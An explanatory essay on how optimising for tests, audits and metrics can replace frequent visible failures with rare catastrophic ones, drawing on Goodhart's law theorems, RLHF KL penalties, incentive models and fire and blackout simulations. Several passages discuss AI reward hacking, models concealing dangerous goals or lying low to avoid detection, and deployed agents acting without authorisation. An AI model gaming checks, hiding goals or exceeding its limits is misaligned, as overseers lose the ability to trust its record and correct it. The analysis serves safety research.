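# How optimising for a compliance check can turn frequent visible failures into rare catastrophic ones

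## What it means for frequent failures to become rare ones

Organisations often judge a complicated activity by checking part of it. Schools set examinations, regulators audit banks, hospitals track waiting times, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) test their models before release. A compliance check is any test, audit, metric or monitor that a person, organisation or machine must pass, and it covers only some of what they do. A visible failure is one that the check or ordinary use reveals. Passing the check means getting rid of visible failures, which is often an improvement. But writers on finance, ecology and AI have also described a worse result, in which frequent small failures disappear while rare, severe ones remain or become likelier, so that a disaster follows a long clean record (a period or number of tasks with no recorded failure).

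### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Most checks measure a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the actual goal. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists several: test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare, and citation counts for good research. Even a carefully designed proxy can differ from its goal. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points out that people have to construct a proxy with limited time and resources, so it leaves out long-term consequences and relies on samples. An exam, for example, can include only so many questions. *Beyond Targets*, a commentary on New Zealand's six-hour target for emergency departments, describes the same kind of gap. The target was meant to prevent inappropriately long waits, but a hospital where everybody waits six hours would meet it without achieving that purpose.

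Automated checks have such gaps too. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) discusses reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its training signal without doing what the signal was meant to reward. One example is a verifier that runs visible tests but doesn't check the resources a solution uses. Training against that verifier can favour wasteful solutions, even if the AI system doesn't understand the defect.

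The general observation is called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people use it to control events. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* credits the better-known wording to Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that Campbell's closely related law, about the corruption of social indicators, arguably came first. It defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation destroying the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. Of the variants it separates, extremal Goodhart bears most directly on rare failures. It occurs when optimisation reaches unusual cases where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.

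Neth uses a small example to show both the force of the law and its limits. Total value is the sum of happiness (x) and beauty (y). Resources are limited, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. The best attainable state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If a planner can measure only happiness and maximises it, resources move from beauty to happiness until beauty reaches zero and total value is about 4.25. That is a loss for a planner who started with 3 of each, a total of 6, but a gain for one who started with 2 of each, a total of 4. The example rests on a theorem Neth takes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which says that under fairly general conditions, fully maximising a proxy leaves every feature it omits at its lowest possible value. How bad that is depends on how much the omitted features mattered and how low they could go.

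Neth mostly leaves uncertainty out of the model, and Goodhart's law in this general form concerns how much value is lost, not whether it is lost in small regular amounts or all at once. The claim about catastrophes is narrower, since it requires a check that misses the rare, extreme outcomes in the tail of the distribution. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they were designed for. Such a gauge can be accurate every ordinary day but wrong in a storm strong enough to damage buildings.

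### Two systems and their records

Suppose two systems do the same job, and that each task succeeds or fails independently of the others. System A fails once in 100 tasks, and each failure causes 1 unit of harm. System B fails once in 10,000 tasks, and each failure causes 1,000 units of harm.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure per task | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cost of one failure | 1 | 1,000 |
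| Expected loss per task | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Expected failures in 1,000 tasks | 10 | 0.1 |
| Chance of a clean record over 1,000 tasks | about 0.004% | about 90% |

The expected loss is the chance of failure multiplied by the damage a failure does, and B's is ten times A's. B succeeds on each task with probability 0.9999, so its chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90. An inspector who counts failures over 1,000 tasks will therefore almost always prefer B, despite its higher expected loss.

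Rarer failures are worse overall only if each one is severe enough to outweigh the drop in frequency. If each of B's failures caused a loss of 50 instead of 1,000, B would lose half as much per task as A and would deserve its better record. At a loss of 100 per B failure, the two would lose the same amount per task. But a count of failures doesn't show whether the loss from each B failure is above or below 100, and nine times in ten B's record contains no failure to measure.

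### Four routes

The table compares two systems, but the claim is about one system whose failures change from A's kind to B's as someone works to improve its record. This can happen in four ways.

Concealment removes the visible failures from the record but leaves the rare ones as likely as before. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who alters test scores. The pupils know what they knew before, but no one can tell from the marks who has fallen behind. Suppose a system has both A's small failures and B's large ones, with an expected loss of 0.11 per task. If its operators hide the small failures, the loss is still 0.11. If they repair the small failures and leave the large ones alone, it drops to 0.10. In both cases a large failure is as likely as before, but the record over 1,000 tasks will probably be spotless, without the ten or so small failures that might have led someone to look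 further.

The other three routes do increase the danger. In the trade route, the optimiser accepts rare large losses in return for fewer small ones. An employee whose manager counts late arrivals can leave home earlier or drive faster. Driving faster prevents the lateness but adds a small chance of a crash, which does not appear in the manager's count until it happens. Speeding can become a habit because it keeps the count low, even if the driver never weighs the lateness against the risk of a crash.

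In build-up, stopping the small failures lets the conditions for a large one accumulate over time. A household that covers each month's shortfall with a credit card never misses a bill, but its debt grows until the card stops working and all the bills go unpaid together. Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015), in *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, found a related effect in mathematical models of a lake, a fishery and a cattle range. In the lake model, which represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, phosphorus gathers in the sediment. The water stays clear while the yearly phosphorus load is below 1.47 grams per square metre and settles into a murky state above 1.84. If the operator of a sewage plant adjusts each year's discharge to offset recent swings, the water quality varies less from year to year. But it varies more over periods longer than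 about six years, and the lake leaves its clear state at a lower load than it would without the adjustments. Likewise, the fish population collapsed at a lower rate of harvest when the manager evened out the catch, and the grass on the range collapsed at a lower density of cattle.

Carpenter and colleagues add that steadiness suppresses information managers need in order to learn, and removes pressures that may build tolerance of stress. The first effect is close to concealment, so a single policy can turn frequent failures into rare ones by more than one route.

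Relaxation happens when the people around the system loosen safeguards or lose skill because nothing has gone wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes an illustration from the AI developer Anthropic, in which a careful, seasoned mountain guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice because clients will follow the seasoned guide onto ground where they would never follow the novice. In the table's example, suppose B's clean record persuades its owners to give it ten times as much work. Its failure rate per task stays the same, but the chance of at least one disaster rises from about 10% over 1,000 tasks to about 63% over 10,000. If the owners also dismiss the person who used to catch its errors, the rate per task rises too.

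Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports such a combination for the model Claude Mythos Preview. The company judged it the best-aligned model it had released (roughly, the one whose behaviour best matched what its developers intended) and still rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also found that the model was more capable than any predecessor and was used more autonomously. People may hand over more work because a model can do more, whether or not its record has reassured them, so this is not a pure case of relaxation.

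### What would count against the claim

Small and large failures may share causes, in which case work that removes the small ones also removes the large ones. This view has a long history in the study of workplace accidents. In the earlier example of a system with an expected loss of 0.11 per task, a repair that cuts both kinds of failure tenfold lowers the loss to 0.011, so the cleaner record reflects a real improvement. Evidence that minor and severe failures fall together when a system is optimised for a compliance check would count directly against the claim. Finding such evidence requires counting severe failures separately, because almost all the failures in a total will be minor.

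Anthropic's risk report contains a version of this argument for AI. The company reasons that its earlier models could not reliably hide dangerous goals across a very large volume of use, so it considers it very unlikely that any of them steadily pursued such goals without some intermediate failure revealing it. It notes that the argument could fail if someone had corrupted the training data, or if a model did nothing noticeable for months because it judged the risk of being caught too great. It also gives the argument less weight for Mythos Preview, because the jump in capability from the previous model was larger than usual. Inferring few large failures from few small ones therefore assumes that models cannot reliably hide dangerous goals, and this assumption gets weaker as models become more capable.

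Optimising a proxy does not always do harm. *Beyond Targets* observes that the studies which identified perverse effects of hospital targets also recognised genuine improvements. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) denies that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimisation always makes matters worse. It recommends validating a proxy under the pressures it will face in use, because a correlation found under weaker pressure is not enough. The claim that optimising for a check turns frequent failures into rare catastrophic ones must therefore be conditional, and it remains to be settled which checks have this effect and under how much pressure.

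### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical model or a simulation can show that something is possible. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that for any goal, and any required closeness of match short of perfect, some proxy matches the goal that closely and still ruins it when optimised. The proof constructs such a proxy by adding to the goal a very thin spike of high score at the worst possible state. The spike is too thin to spoil the match, but optimisation eventually concentrates on it. A close match is therefore not a guarantee, though the proof does not show how often a proxy that people would actually choose has such a spike. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) finds that whether the law applies seems to depend on the tail of the proxy, and calls for empirical study of such tails in real applications. Neth acknowledges the same limitation,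 describing the model in *Against Proxy Optimization* as "only a proxy for the phenomenon".

Trials can show what caused a difference in outcomes. When chance alone decides which patients get a drug, or when researchers train two otherwise identical copies of an AI model, one against a check and one without it, a difference too large for luck to explain must come from the drug or the check. But a trial with 1,000 patients in each group would probably record no cases of a harm that affects one patient in 10,000, so a trial informs this question only if the severe outcome is common enough to count or the trial is very large.

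Financial returns, accident statistics and test results over time cover far more cases than trials do, but they show association rather than causation. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) cites Rabanser and colleagues' evaluation of fourteen AI models over eighteen months. Raw accuracy improved substantially, but compliance violations, in which an AI agent acted without the required authorisation or outside its set limits, remained among the most persistent weaknesses. These findings are consistent with the claim that pursuing one measure leaves another kind of failure in place, but they do not establish that pursuing accuracy caused the violations or made them more severe.

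Rabanser and colleagues also examined three high-profile failures of deployed AI agents. In each, internal assessments had rated the agent capable before deployment, but the agent then went ahead even though a necessary condition had not been met. No metric had been set up to catch this error. These cases give a specific and believable account of how a good record can precede a bad outcome. However, they drew attention because they ended badly. Agents that passed similar assessments and then worked without trouble do not get investigated, and without a count of them nobody can say how often agents that pass go on to fail disastrously.

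## What the mathematics of Goodhart's law predicts about rare failures

Mathematical work on Goodhart's law can show when optimising a proxy harder stops helping the goal or starts to damage it. Most of the theorems concern the goal's average value, so using them to predict that frequent failures will give way to rare catastrophic ones requires an extra step from the economics of incentives.

### Four variants of the law

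Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants differ in why the proxy diverges from the goal. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Selecting the highest scores also selects for high noise, so the goal turns out lower than its score. In causal Goodhart, acting on the system breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. A company that uses a wind model to site many windmills may slow the wind there enough to invalidate the model. Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with aims of its own. In one story, possibly a legend, officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them.

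Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart, the variant concerned with unusual cases, into two forms. One is model insufficiency, in which the proxy is a simplification that fits the observed range but fails outside it. Suppose the true benefit of a quantity s is s − 0.01s², and all past observations lie between 0 and 5. Over that range, the simpler rule "benefit equals s" is never wrong by more than 0.25. But the true benefit peaks at 25 when s is 50 and returns to zero when s is 100. When s is 200, the true benefit is −200, while the simpler rule predicts 200. More data from the old range would help only if it were precise enough to reveal the slight curve.

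In a change of regime, the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes beyond some boundary. The goal might equal the proxy plus one constant below the boundary and the proxy plus another constant above it. For example, wind speed varies with height differently near the ground than above the atmosphere's lowest layer, so a rule can be exactly right at the heights where people measured it and wrong higher up. If the second constant is large and negative, the first case to cross the boundary is a disaster, and no one could predict it from data collected below the boundary, however much they had. This fits the pattern of a clean record before a catastrophe, but the equation does not show how likely optimisation is to reach the boundary.

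### A proxy with an error in it

The other theorems start from a simple model, M = G + X, where M is the proxy, G is the goal and X is the error. Optimisation means keeping only the cases where M exceeds some threshold. The theorems describe how the average of G among those cases changes as the threshold rises.

Suppose first that G and X are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and the same variance. Because their distributions are identical, each contributes half of the proxy score on average, so a case with a proxy score of 10 has an expected goal of 5. The proxy score is twice the expected goal, but raising the threshold still improves the goal on average.

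Normal distributions are light-tailed. The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. In the table below, the goal and the normal error both have a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The heavy-tailed error exceeds any value x above 1 with probability 1/x³.

| Minimum proxy score | Average goal, normal error | Average goal, heavy-tailed error |
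|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

With the heavy-tailed error, moderate selection improves the average goal, but strong selection loses that gain. The probability of a goal above 10, which a case needs to pass a threshold of 10 on merit alone, is less than one in 10²³. The probability of an error above 10 is one in 1,000. Nearly every case over the threshold therefore got there by error, and its goal is close to what a random draw would give. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more generally that if goal and error are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the average goal returns to its unselected level as the threshold rises. "Catastrophic" in the title refers to losing all the gain from optimising, not to a disaster.

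The tails also affect how value is spread among the selected cases. If goal and error follow the same normal distribution, each usually contributes about half of an extreme score. If they follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, one is usually enormous and the other ordinary, and either is equally likely to be the enormous one. The average goal value is half the score in both situations, but in the heavy-tailed one, about half the selected cases are excellent and about half are nearly worthless.

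El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask whether the proxy still ranks the top candidates correctly. When the proxy's error is normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law (a common heavy-tailed form), the correlation turns negative. A candidate that does poorly on the goal needs a larger error to reach the cutoff for top scorers, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further the candidate is expected to overshoot the cutoff. Among the candidates that pass, the worst therefore tend to score highest.

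For errors of this kind, the overall correlation between the measure and the goal roughly limits how selective one can safely be. At a correlation of 0.9, choosing fewer than about the top half can be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The danger also depends on whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that if both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top scorers approaches 1.

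### When the error depends on the goal

If goal and error are independent, selection cannot push the average goal below its starting level, because a high score is never evidence of a worse goal. But real errors may well depend on the goal. For example, a firm with dangerous products has more to hide from an inspector than a firm with safe ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which selecting for high scores makes the goal worse without limit because the error depends on the goal. The goal's value is never positive, and worse values are exponentially rarer. The error has the same variance and a mean of zero at every level of the goal, so an auditor who compared only means and variances would find no problem. But the tail of the error is slightly heavier where the goal is worse. The highest scores therefore come disproportionately from the worst cases, and the average goal value among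 cases scoring above a threshold goes to minus infinity as the threshold rises.

In this construction, however, the goal's value after selection falls very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the threshold. Raising the threshold from 1,000 to 1,000,000 lowers it by only about one standard deviation of the goal. The theorem proves that ordinary statistical checks can miss a harmful proxy, but no selection that people could carry out would come close to producing the infinite loss it describes.

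Majka and El-Mhamdi, in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence in two further cases. When goal and error are normally distributed but correlated, the average goal among the selected cases approaches the threshold multiplied by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). Here a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance, which is positive when they tend to rise together. Equal variances and no covariance give the earlier figure of one half. If the goal varies more than the error, the multiplier is positive and selection helps, whatever the covariance. Otherwise the multiplier can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so each additional point of proxy score lowers the average goal by a quarter of a point, even though both tails are light.

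Their other example combines an exponentially distributed goal with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the goal is close to zero. Selection drives the goal to its minimum of zero, and does this faster when the error's tail is lighter. Doubling the threshold divides the average goal by about 4 for one heavy tail and by about 16 for a lighter one. This reverses the usual ranking, in which heavier tails are more dangerous. The result depends on which cases have large errors as well as on how large the errors get.

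A small simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows that a proxy can correlate strongly with a goal and still be a poor thing to maximise. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it has already shown them, and the proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the algorithm, the correlation between proxy score and true score was 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986, while the best version had a true score of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang caution that such a simple example is not compelling evidence of what happens in practice.

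### Staying close to a trusted model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, AI developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train a language model to score well on it. This proxy is reliable only for familiar kinds of text, so the standard defence against its errors is to subtract a penalty from the score when the language model's behaviour moves away from that of the original model.

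The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible output x, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability P(x) under the new model and its probability Q(x) under the trusted one. Then average these logarithms using the new model's probabilities:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The result is measured in nats and is zero when the models are identical. Because it is an average, outputs that the new model rarely produces carry little weight.

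Suppose a disastrous action has a probability of one in a billion under the trusted model and one in 10,000 under the new one, and every other probability shrinks very slightly. The action adds 0.0001 × ln(100,000), or about 0.00115 nats, to the KL divergence between the models, and the rest subtracts about 0.0001, for a total of about 0.001 nats. Changing a fair coin so that it lands heads 52.3% of the time gives about the same divergence. Yet the action is now 100,000 times as likely and occurs as often as the failures of System B in the earlier comparison.

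Making the action rarer under the trusted model hardly increases the divergence needed to reach a given probability, because the divergence depends on the logarithm of the original probability. If the original probability were one in a billion billion, raising it to one in 10,000 would require a divergence of about 0.003 nats. The divergence becomes infinite only if the trusted model could never take the action. A tight limit on divergence cannot keep a rare action as rare as it was, but it does stop the action from becoming common, since raising its probability from one in a billion to 1% would require about 0.15 nats.

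Kwa and colleagues prove that heavy-tailed rewards make this weakness exploitable. Suppose that under the trusted model the reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³, as the error did in the table. A new model can raise its average reward by about 1.5 by earning more than 1,000 on one output in 1,000, with a KL divergence from the trusted model of about 0.013 nats. It can achieve the same gain by earning more than a million on one output in a million, with a divergence of only about 0.00003 nats. The divergence needed for this gain approaches zero as the high-reward outputs become rarer and their rewards larger. If rewards were normally distributed with a variance of 1, the same gain would require at least 1.1 nats. When the goal itself is light-tailed, a model that stays this close to the trusted one can have an enormous average reward while doing almost no more good than before.

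The theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, including damage. If the damage done by the trusted model is heavy-tailed, there is a model with arbitrarily large expected damage whose KL divergence from the trusted model is close to zero. Training favours such a model only if the damage, or something that accompanies it, raises the reward.

The theorems also come closest here to predicting a shift from frequent to rare failures, because for a given gain in reward the penalty is lower when reward hacking is rarer and more extreme. But Kwa and colleagues expect training to lower the quality of ordinary responses instead. They consider an AI system that can adjust that quality, how often it hacks and how severe each hack is. To raise the reward without a larger divergence, the system has to hack more severely, and either hack less often or let quality fall. Once the reward is already large,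 they argue, letting quality fall allows a much larger gain than hacking less often. If this informal argument is right, ordinary work would visibly deteriorate, so the system would not have a clean record. They also note that the extreme models in their proof are only one of many families that score well, so training may never reach them.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in practice. They tested a small and a medium-sized reward model on tens of thousands of sequences of text, some random and some written by a language model. The rewards mostly looked normally distributed, although the medium-sized model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A search for unusually high-scoring inputs found only modest rewards, on very improbable text. Producing that text 1% of the time would require over 13 nats of KL divergence from the original model and add about 0.02 to the average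 reward. Light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Other researchers have nonetheless measured over-optimisation of reward models, which Kwa and colleagues think may come from errors that depend on the goal.

A developer can remove the heavy tail by capping the reward, but for some goals this creates a new problem. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose actual profits and losses are heavy-tailed. If the reward caps both, the agent has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous. Limits on value at risk, a measure banks use, can have a similar gap.

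### From a worse average to a rarer failure

These results describe the average value of the goal under selection, and very different patterns of failure can have the same average. An expected loss of 0.1 per task could be a loss of 0.1 on every task or a loss of 1,000 once in 10,000 tasks. The theorems also take the error as given and do not explain why someone under pressure to pass a check would prevent one kind of failure by allowing more of another.

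Economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model that choice in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, where an employer (the principal) pays a worker (the agent) to do several tasks. If the employer can measure some tasks more easily than others, rewarding the measured ones draws effort away from the rest. How strongly this happens depends on how the tasks interact. As *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) summarises, economists call two tasks substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier.

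*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the model to AI. The agent has a fixed amount of effort to divide among many aspects of quality, and a check rewards only some of them. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts less effort into the unrewarded aspects than its developer would want, provided the check has some influence on its behaviour. The shortfall is smaller where one kind of work improves both a rewarded and an unrewarded aspect.

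They also argue that checks cover a shrinking share of what matters as AI agents gain more tools, because tools can fail in combination. Ten tools have 10 individual uses and 45 pairings, while 100 tools have 100 uses and 4,950 pairings. If every pairing matters, a check that could test five uses or pairings per tool would cover about 91% of them with 10 tools and about 10% with 100. The share still shrinks eventually if only a fixed fraction of pairings matter. But the argument assumes that each pairing that matters needs its own test, which may be too pessimistic if one test can reveal faults in many pairings.

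*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when leaving something valuable out of a reward becomes serious. In its example, the designers of a content recommendation system value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four quantities cannot add up to more than 100, so their total is highest, at 20, when each is 5. If optimisation pushes diversity and well-being down to zero, revenue and engagement rise to about 7.1 each and the total is 14.1. If the system starts with too little revenue and engagement, the total can rise at first and fall later.

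The main theorem of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy for long enough must end badly. Moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted quantity must be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere. Leaving office tidiness out of the proxy therefore cannot cause a catastrophe in this model, because untidiness can do only limited harm, but leaving out reactor safety can. The model also assumes that resources are scarce. If the system can hold every omitted quantity constant, or if people revise the proxy often enough as priorities change, optimisation can keep improving the overall outcome. The meta-review from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, recorded a concern about how far the results apply to current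 real-world settings.

### Two failures and one budget of effort

For example, a team might have 10 units of effort to divide between preventing small failures, which each cause a loss of 1, and large failures, which each cause a loss of 1,000. With no effort, a small failure occurs in 1 task in 10 and a large failure in 1 task in 10,000, so each kind causes an expected loss of 0.1 per task. Spending e units on one kind of failure divides its rate by 1 + e. The team therefore minimises its total expected loss by spending 5 units on each kind.

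Management then introduces a check and fines the team for the full cost of every failure the check detects. It detects 90% of small failures but only 10% of large ones, perhaps because the damage from a large failure takes years to come to light. To pay as little as possible, the team minimises

0.9 × 0.1/(1 + small effort) + 0.1 × 0.1/(1 + large effort)

At the minimum, 1 + S = 3(1 + L), where S is the effort on small failures and L is the effort on large ones. The factor of 3 is the square root of 0.9/0.1. The team therefore puts 8 of its 10 units of effort into small failures and 2 into large ones. If the check detects no large failures, the team puts all 10 units into small ones.

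| | Best division (5 and 5) | Check detects 10% of large failures (8 and 2) | Check detects no large failures (10 and 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small failures | 1 in 60 tasks | 1 in 90 | 1 in 110 |
| Large failures | 1 in 60,000 tasks | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Small failures detected per 1,000 tasks | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Expected loss per task | 0.033 | 0.044 | 0.109 |

In this example of the trade route, moving from the best division of effort to 8 and 2 cuts detected failures by a third, doubles the rate of large failures and raises expected loss by a third. The fine was proportional to the damage, so the distortion comes entirely from the difference in detection rates. A check that only counted failures would distort effort even with perfect detection, because a loss of 1,000 would count the same as a loss of 1.

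Large failures become more frequent only if the team was already working to prevent them, because otherwise it has no effort to withdraw. A higher rate of large failures also doesn't always mean more harm overall. If the team had previously devoted all 10 units of effort to large failures, they would occur once in 110,000 tasks and the expected loss would be 0.109. After the check, they would occur once in 30,000 tasks, but the expected loss would fall to 0.044 because the team had badly neglected small failures before.

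More effort can also offset the shift. If the fines lead the team to raise its budget from 10 units to 22, it spends 17 on small failures and 5 on large ones, and the rate of large failures stays at 1 in 60,000. With a budget above 22, both kinds become rarer than they were before the check. The prediction of harm is therefore strongest where staff, time or money is fixed.

Shared causes also weaken the effect. Suppose each unit of effort spent on small failures is also half as effective against large ones as a unit spent on them directly. Moving from an even split to 10 units on small failures and none on large ones then raises the rate of large failures from 1 in 85,000 to 1 in 60,000, a much smaller change than the sixfold rise in the table. With a fixed budget, the shift makes large failures rarer only if work on small failures prevents large ones better than direct work does. If preventing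 small failures causes large ones, as when a driver speeds to avoid being late, even extra effort can make large failures more common.

Large failures also become rarer when the team itself cares about harm. In Wang and Huang's model, agents respond partly to the check and partly to the principal's actual goal. If the team gives three quarters of its attention to the fines and one quarter to the real damage, it spends 7 units on small failures and 3 on large ones, even when the check detects no large failures. Large failures then occur once in 40,000 tasks instead of once in 10,000.

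An employer may therefore do better with weaker incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom say their model can explain fixed wages even where good, objective measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. In the example, a team on fixed pay that cared about all the damage would keep the even division. A check on its work would find 15 small failures per 1,000 tasks instead of 10, and large failures would be half as frequent.

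## Simulations of forest fires and power grids

In the budget example, large failures became more frequent as soon as the team moved effort away from preventing them. Build-up takes longer to have this effect, because whatever feeds a large failure, such as dry wood in a forest, has to accumulate first. Much of the evidence on build-up comes from simulations, because nobody can run a controlled experiment on a national grid for decades.

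### The forest-fire model

The forest-fire model is a grid of squares, each either empty or holding one tree. At every step, new trees sprout on a few randomly chosen empty squares. Lightning occasionally strikes a random square. If it hits a tree, the fire spreads from neighbour to neighbour until it has burned the whole cluster of connected trees.

While trees are sparse, clusters are small and fires hardly affect the forest. As the forest fills up, clusters merge. If trees are placed at random on a large square grid, a cluster first spans the grid when trees cover about 59% of the squares, a density called the critical point. Once clusters are that large, a single strike can clear much of the forest, which then regrows. The review *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that the forest eventually settles into a state in which fire sizes follow a power law. Physicists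 call this self-organised criticality, because the system reaches the critical state without anyone adjusting the density.

Now suppose a fire brigade puts out every fire that starts in a small cluster. The trees it saves make the forest denser, and small clusters join into ones too large for the brigade to save. Over a long period, as many trees must burn as grow. If 100 trees grow between one strike and the next, for example, 90% of strikes might burn 20 trees each and 10% might burn 820 each, for an average of 100 per strike. If the brigade stops all the small fires, the large ones must make up the whole average, either by burning 1,000 trees each or by occurring on about 12% of strikes. The actual increase would be somewhat smaller, because a fuller forest has fewer empty squares for new trees.

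Large fires increase by only about a fifth in this example because small fires did only 18% of the burning. If small fires had done 90% of it, the large ones would have to burn ten times as much as before. How much fuel builds up therefore depends on how much the small fires used to remove.

*Sand and fire* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion with an older model, in which grains of sand, here representing fuel, fall at random on a grid and cause avalanches where they pile up. It finds that prescribed burning (deliberately lighting controlled fires) generally reduces the risk of destructive wildfires, both in simulations and in historical fire data. It also cites Yoder and others (2011), who found that small early-season fires make a region more resistant if they burn out naturally, and that aggressively suppressing them can make large fires significantly more frequent.

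Real fire sizes resemble those in the forest-fire model. *Forest fires* (Malamud, Morein and Turcotte, 1998) found that they follow power laws over many orders of magnitude, and concluded that the numbers of small and medium fires can be used to estimate the risk of large ones. But this estimate would be misleading if a brigade stopped only small fires, because the number of small fires would fall while the risk of large ones rose. The model is far simpler than a real forest, and *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* notes that nobody seriously proposes it as an accurate picture of one.

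### Preventing small blackouts on a simulated grid

When a power line fails, the electricity it carried shifts to other lines and may overload them, so one failure can start a cascade. *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation* (David Newman, Carreras, Lynch and Dobson, 2011) simulates such cascades on a grid that also changes slowly. From day to day, demand fluctuates and lines sometimes fail. Over the years, growing demand brings the grid closer to its limits, and engineers move it away again by strengthening the lines involved in blackouts. The growth in demand plays the same role as new trees in the forest.

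The researchers then tried to prevent small cascades by keeping overloaded lines in service unless at least 10 were overloaded at once. Blackouts with 1 to 10 line outages fell by 40%, but those with either no line outages or more than 10 together rose by 110%. In a blackout with no line outages, customers lose power although every line still works. The total number of blackouts fell by only 15%. These percentages imply that about five in six of the original blackouts had 1 to 10 line outages, which gives roughly the following numbers.

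| Line outages in the blackout | Before the policy | After the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 833 | 500 |
| None, or more than 10 | 167 | 350 |
| Total | 1,000 | 850 |

The policy prevented 333 blackouts in one group and added 183 in the other. Assuming the average damage per blackout stayed the same within each group, total damage would rise if a blackout in the growing group did more than about 1.8 times as much damage as one in the shrinking group. But the growing group includes blackouts without any line outages, so its 110% increase does not measure the increase in the largest cascades alone.

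With a threshold of 30 lines instead of 10, results improved at once, so the policy would have looked successful in its first few years. Results then worsened over more than 13 simulated years, as operators came to run the grid closer to its limits. Blackouts prompt upgrades, so fewer blackouts also meant fewer upgrades.

Strengthening the lines had the opposite effect, with fewer large blackouts and more small ones. This can happen because some failures that would have become large end early and are counted as small. As a simple example, suppose each failed line has an 80% chance of bringing down one more. The chance that at least ten more lines fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and the chance that exactly one more fails is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. If stronger lines cut the 80% to 70%, the first chance drops to about 3% and the second rises to 21%. An inspector who counted small blackouts would therefore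 prefer the 10-line threshold to stronger lines, even though stronger lines were better at preventing large blackouts.

### Suppression bias

Firefighting can leave a landscape with mostly severe fires even if no fuel builds up. Crews can usually put out a mild fire, but they can do little against an intense one in hot, dry, windy weather. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change and fuel accumulation* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) calls the result suppression bias. Suppose that 90 of 100 fires would be mild and 10 severe, and that crews put out 81 of the mild ones and 1 of the severe ones. Nine of each remain, so the share of severe fires rises from a tenth to half, even though there is one fewer of them. Any filter that catches some failures more easily than others has this effect, so the failures left in an AI model after testing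 will tend to be the kinds that tests tend to miss.

To isolate the bias, Kreider and colleagues simulated each fire independently, so no fire changed the fuel available to another. They ran every fire under five policies, keeping its weather, terrain and fuel the same. The policies ranged from no suppression to a maximum in which crews reached the fire within an hour and fought it as effectively as ground crews can. They simulated two sets of 5 million fires, varying how dry the fuel was in one set and how much fuel there was in the other.

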